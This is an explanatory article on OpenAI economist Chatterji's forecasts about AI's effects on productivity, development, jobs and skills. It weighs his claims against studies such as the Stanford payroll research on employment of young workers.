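His other example was agricultural extension, in which trained advisers help farmers choose seeds, fertilizer and methods. He roughly estimated that for every farmer who gets this help, ten do not. He said a productivity gain of 10% to 30% would change a subsistence farmer's life. In 2026 he told iCapital that people in rich countries worry about AI replacing experts, but in many places AI is the first expert anyone has been able to consult. In August 2026 he discussed AI and development with the Columbia economist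 Daniel Björkegren at an event advertised as OpenAI Forum's *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026).

Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use was growing faster in poorer countries than in rich ones, although growth rates tend to be high when few people have started using a technology.

Whether the advice helps is less certain. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, describes an experiment that gave some small business owners in Kenya an AI mentor through WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no clear difference to their business results. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups got similar advice, but the weaker owners tended to ask about harder problems. This counts against Chatterji's hope, since struggling owners most need a first expert.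 However, the mentor ran on GPT-4, and newer models might do better.

### How his 2025 forecasts have held up

In July 2025, Chatterji predicted "massive discoveries" within a couple of years, especially in drugs and materials. He also expected finance, consulting and research-based companies to change faster than health care and education, where regulation slows things down.

The discoveries have come fastest in mathematics, which he did not single out. In the month of his forecast, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since solved open research problems. One would expect mathematics to move fastest, because mathematicians can check a proof on a computer, without a laboratory or patients.

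Drugs are taking longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. In a small Phase 2 trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out more air after twelve weeks, on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. The drug still has to succeed in larger trials. Insilico found it well before Chatterji made his forecast, so it is better evidence of how long trials take than of a recent burst of discovery.

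His ranking of industries is harder to check. Regulation cannot be the whole explanation, since banks and drug companies are also heavily regulated. Chatterji's other reason was that skilled employees in finance and research would bring AI tools to work themselves, but teachers and students did that too. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in the same conversation that education was the fastest-growing group of users. Official statistics may not be enough to check the ranking, because statisticians often measure the output of public schools by what the schools cost. A school that taught more with the same budget could therefore show no productivity gain.

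US output per hour has recently grown by roughly 2% a year, up from an average of about 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. If AI caused a fifth of the difference, it would be adding about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, more than the 0.07 points that Acemoglu's estimate implies.

Nobody can yet say that AI caused the pickup in productivity growth, which began before most companies used AI much. New equipment such as data centers can also raise output per hour by itself. The effect of AI investment is easier to measure because statisticians count the spending as it happens, and the highest estimate Chatterji cited to iCapital put its contribution at 1% of GDP. The figures so far fit Chatterji's sequence of investment first and productivity later, but they would also fit if most of AI's contribution to growth came from the spending boom.

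## What does Chatterji say AI will do to jobs and skills?

When workers become more productive, a company can make the same amount with fewer people, or make more with the people it has. Chatterji expects some of each. He has said since early 2025 that AI complements many workers and substitutes for some, but by 2026 he had become more worried about people looking for their first job.

### Complement or substitute

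In the spring of 2025, Chatterji told students at Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy that AI would complement many human skills and replace some. The school quotes his hope that it would make people better at their jobs and be "a substitute for the work we do not want to do." But employers usually decide what to automate based on cost, and the cheapest task to automate may be one that a worker enjoys and gets paid for. Chatterji said public policy would have to encourage helpful uses of AI and limit the harm where it replaced jobs.

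That summer, Chatterji spoke with Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, in the OpenAI Forum conversation *The Effects of AI on Talent Management and Workforce Development* (2025). Fuller said that he and Accenture's research arm had modeled the share of working hours AI could replace or assist in about 900 occupations. The average was 41%. AI would make a roofer only about 9% more productive, but it could do more than 70% of the work of a credit or financial analyst. Fuller also thought that at least half of consulting firms' revenue was at risk. Chatterji replied that consultants might find new work helping companies adopt AI.

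Fuller expected AI to make many entry-level jobs uneconomical to fill with inexperienced people, but also to remove technical requirements that had kept people out of other jobs. Chatterji said of the predicted job losses, "I'm not sure the data heretofore is backing that up." He was more interested in the jobs AI might open up, and suggested that people who couldn't code might use AI to get jobs that used to require coding. Less than four weeks later, three Stanford economists published payroll data that supported Fuller's warning about entry-level jobs.

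In the Forum talk *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (September 4, 2025), Chatterji described the jobs at risk more specifically as remote jobs with little human contact, in which people turn structured information into standard reports. He gave call centers as an example. He also argued that companies would not simply divide a fixed amount of work between people and AI agents, because there is no limit to how much code the economy can use.

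In its report of the same name, OpenAI put the Stanford study in a footnote, where it called the study "important early evidence" and promised to review its methods. In the main text, it described the data on software engineering as "a different story," in which AI helped developers do more. The study deserved more space as the best evidence against the company's view, since software engineering was one of the occupations that worried the Stanford team.

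At the Semafor World Economy Summit in October 2025, Chatterji called AI "more of an accelerant to what you're doing, rather than a substitute," according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers*. He based this on his team's study of ChatGPT, which found that users asked for advice more often than for finished work. But chat records cannot show whether a company decided not to hire a graduate.

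### Would cheaper advice create more work?

One of Chatterji's reasons for optimism is that AI could bring professionals new customers. He told Mayne on the OpenAI Podcast that cheap AI would give legal and financial advice to people who had never been able to afford it. Some of them would then buy a property or expand a business, which would complicate their affairs, and they would take the harder questions to professionals who had never served them. He thought real estate agents, insurance brokers and financial advisers could gain.

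Lightcap asked whether demand for legal services would rise 1,000 times if good legal advice became 100 times cheaper. The answer depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Lightcap's numbers imply an elasticity of 1.5, because 100 to the power of 1.5 is 1,000. He had noticed that demand rose disproportionately whenever OpenAI cut the price of its models, but demand for legal services may not respond to price in the same way as demand for AI.

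A made-up example shows why elasticity matters so much. Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for each legal case by 40%, and the price of a case also falls by 40%. Each case then takes 0.6 times as much labor, while the number of cases grows by a factor of 0.6 to the power of minus the elasticity. Multiplying the two gives the change in employment:

employment afterward ÷ employment before = 0.6^(1 − elasticity)

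Employment rises by about 29% at Lightcap's elasticity of 1.5, falls by about 23% at 0.5, and stays the same at 1.

The example favors Chatterji's argument because it assumes that customers get the whole saving. If labor makes up only 60% of a law firm's costs, a 40% cut in labor per case lowers the price by 24%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the firm then gets about 51% more cases but needs about 9% fewer people. The example also assumes that people handle their usual share of the new cases. If AI can handle the harder questions too, demand could rise a thousandfold without creating many jobs for lawyers.

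The elasticities are uncertain. For its 2026 jobs transition framework, OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 model to estimate how much more of each occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. The estimated elasticities were among the highest for software developers and graphic designers, 0.8 for home health aides, and between 0.3 and 0.45 for teachers. OpenAI calls these estimates largely consistent with published research, but one study it cites found an elasticity of 0.72 for teachers in Wisconsin, roughly twice as high. OpenAI also warns that its estimates are rough proxies and no substitute for good causal evidence.

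The framework gives a less optimistic outlook for lawyers than Lightcap does. Clients may still need a lawyer to represent them and take responsibility, but the number of lawyers can fall if each one can handle far more work and lower prices don't attract many new clients.

### Four groups of jobs

The framework sorts 921 occupations with three questions. If AI cannot do much of the work, the job goes into the group with less immediate change. If it can, OpenAI then asks whether using it would reduce the number of workers needed. If cheaper output would attract enough new demand to prevent that, the job may grow. For the remaining jobs, OpenAI asks whether a person is still necessary because of the law, human relationships or physical work. For example, a court reporter's tasks are highly exposed to AI, but most jurisdictions require a human to certify the transcript.

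| Group in OpenAI's framework | Share of jobs | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Will reorganize, perhaps with fewer workers | 24% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

AI may reduce staffing in the first two groups, which hold 42% of jobs. Only 12% are in the group that could grow. OpenAI says these shares are not forecasts of job losses, but they are more sobering than Chatterji's talk of an accelerant. In his foreword, he warned against "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact."

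So far, unemployment has risen most in the group that OpenAI expects AI to affect least. This counts against the idea that AI is already putting large numbers of people out of work. But the government survey behind the figures classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the four groups don't include graduates who have never had one.

Chatterji made a similar case at the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, where he told the story of his father's computer. According to The Star, he said that a job's exposure to AI did not mean AI would replace it, and that software jobs had not shrunk "to the same extent people were predicting." He may be right about the total number of jobs, but that number can stay stable while employment shifts from younger workers to older ones.

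### First jobs

The best-known warning about entry-level work came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. In May 2025, he predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That September, he said the public deserved to know that large job losses were possible.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tested for early signs of such losses. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, covering millions of workers. They compared employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI with that of the same age group in less exposed ones. They also controlled for changes that affected a whole company, so that if high interest rates made a firm cut back everywhere, the cuts would not count as an effect of AI.

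The first version, in August 2025, found that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the others since late 2022. The November version, with data through September, put the decline at 16%. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. Companies adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, and pay changed less. The declines were largest where AI automated tasks instead of assisting people. The result held when the team left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely.

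In August, with data through June, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that the gap had grown to 19%. They still found no widespread job losses across the economy. The 19% is the gap between young workers in exposed jobs and their peers in less exposed ones. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 89.

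The three percentages do not form a single series. On the measure that gives 19% for June 2026, the gap was already about 15% in July 2025, according to a Chinese account of the revision by 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*. If the gap kept growing by four points every eleven months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, the end of Amodei's five-year period. His forecast would then look too high, but AI has not been improving at a steady pace, and a gap between two groups of workers is only a rough test of a claim about all entry-level office jobs.

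冷眸 also reports that the gap comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and lists several cautions. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. Part of the gap opened before generative AI was widespread. The results also depend more on the choice of statistical model once the economists control for each firm's overall hiring.

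Chatterji discussed the study in an interview that iCapital's *The Bridge* (2026) released on August 19, a week after the Stanford team announced its revision. He said that getting a first job was the part of the labor market that worried him most. He called the study "really well done" but said that nobody was certain AI was the cause, and that people should neither dismiss the result nor rely on it too heavily. His views changed most clearly on this point. In July 2025 he doubted that the data showed a problem, but a year later he accepted that it did and questioned only how much of the problem to blame on AI.

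Other research points to weaker hiring of beginners. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that companies adopting AI cut early-career hiring by 22%. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) estimates that employment of workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 8% because fewer young people entered them. That age group makes up only about a quarter of employment, so the decline lowers the total by about 2%, which older workers can easily offset.

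That helps explain why studies of the whole workforce find so little effect from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also found limited immediate effects in surveys combined with official records. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) challenges the timing of the decline, dating it to before the chatbot's release, when rising interest rates were already hurting technology companies.

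The newest evidence gives Chatterji some support. In September 2026, Fairlie and Wu (2026) reported in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August had not jumped compared with earlier summers. It also had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work, which fits the warning Chatterji gave a year earlier.

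In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that summer, only about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

These results can be true together. A computer science graduate who wanted to write software but works in a restaurant has not lost a job to AI and would not raise the unemployment rate, but the payroll data would still show one fewer young programmer. Low graduate unemployment is only partly reassuring, because the harm may appear years later as lower pay or a missed career. The Stanford comparison is better at detecting this kind of change, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused it.

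### What he tells people to learn

Chatterji cannot predict which jobs will exist, so he recommends skills that should be useful in many jobs, such as judgment, social skills, comfort with numbers and the ability to adapt. He still wants his own children to learn their multiplication tables, even though they have calculators. He told Mayne that elementary schools already teach children "how to be a human," which he expects to become more valuable as technical skills get cheaper.

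In the September 2025 talk, he said employers wanted people who were "flexible and fluent," meaning ready for their job to change and practiced at using AI. He advised students to learn the AI tools of the field they care about. He suggested that those who can choose between jobs consider working for a manager who experiments with new technology, even if another employer is more prestigious or pays more.

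By 2026 he was also defending the humanities. He told iCapital that science and engineering still teach people formal logic, but that educators pushed coding too hard a decade ago, at the expense of other subjects. As AI makes more things possible, people have to decide what is worth doing, and he thinks the humanities prepare them for that. Today's advice also calls for caution, since people were just as confident in the earlier advice to learn coding.

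Chatterji expects health care and education to need more people, because countries tend to spend more on both as they get richer. Unlike the argument about cheap legal advice, this one doesn't depend on falling prices. A town might hire more teachers because its residents can afford smaller classes, even if teaching gets no cheaper. AI would have to raise incomes widely for this to happen, however, and he says sharing the gains is the most important policy question.

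He supports his advice on judgment and social skills with research by his coauthor David Deming, who found that people who are good at leading human teams also tend to be good at leading AI agents. This suggests that managers can use an existing skill with AI, but it doesn't show how many managers companies will need. If one good manager can direct agents that do the work of five junior analysts, the skill becomes more valuable while the number of jobs falls.

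The same problem arises with less experienced workers. OpenAI cites a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14% on average and 34% for novices. Chatterji sees such results as a sign that AI can help beginners catch up. But customers don't have more problems just because support gets cheaper, so a company with the same number of calls would need about a quarter fewer novices.

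People also learn judgment partly by doing junior work. Chatterji told iCapital that law firms, consultancies and private equity firms train their future leaders by hiring young analysts, and that he was watching this more closely than anything else. Fuller suggested giving students practical experience before their first job, through internships and course projects. That could help, but an internship still requires an employer willing to spend time on a beginner.
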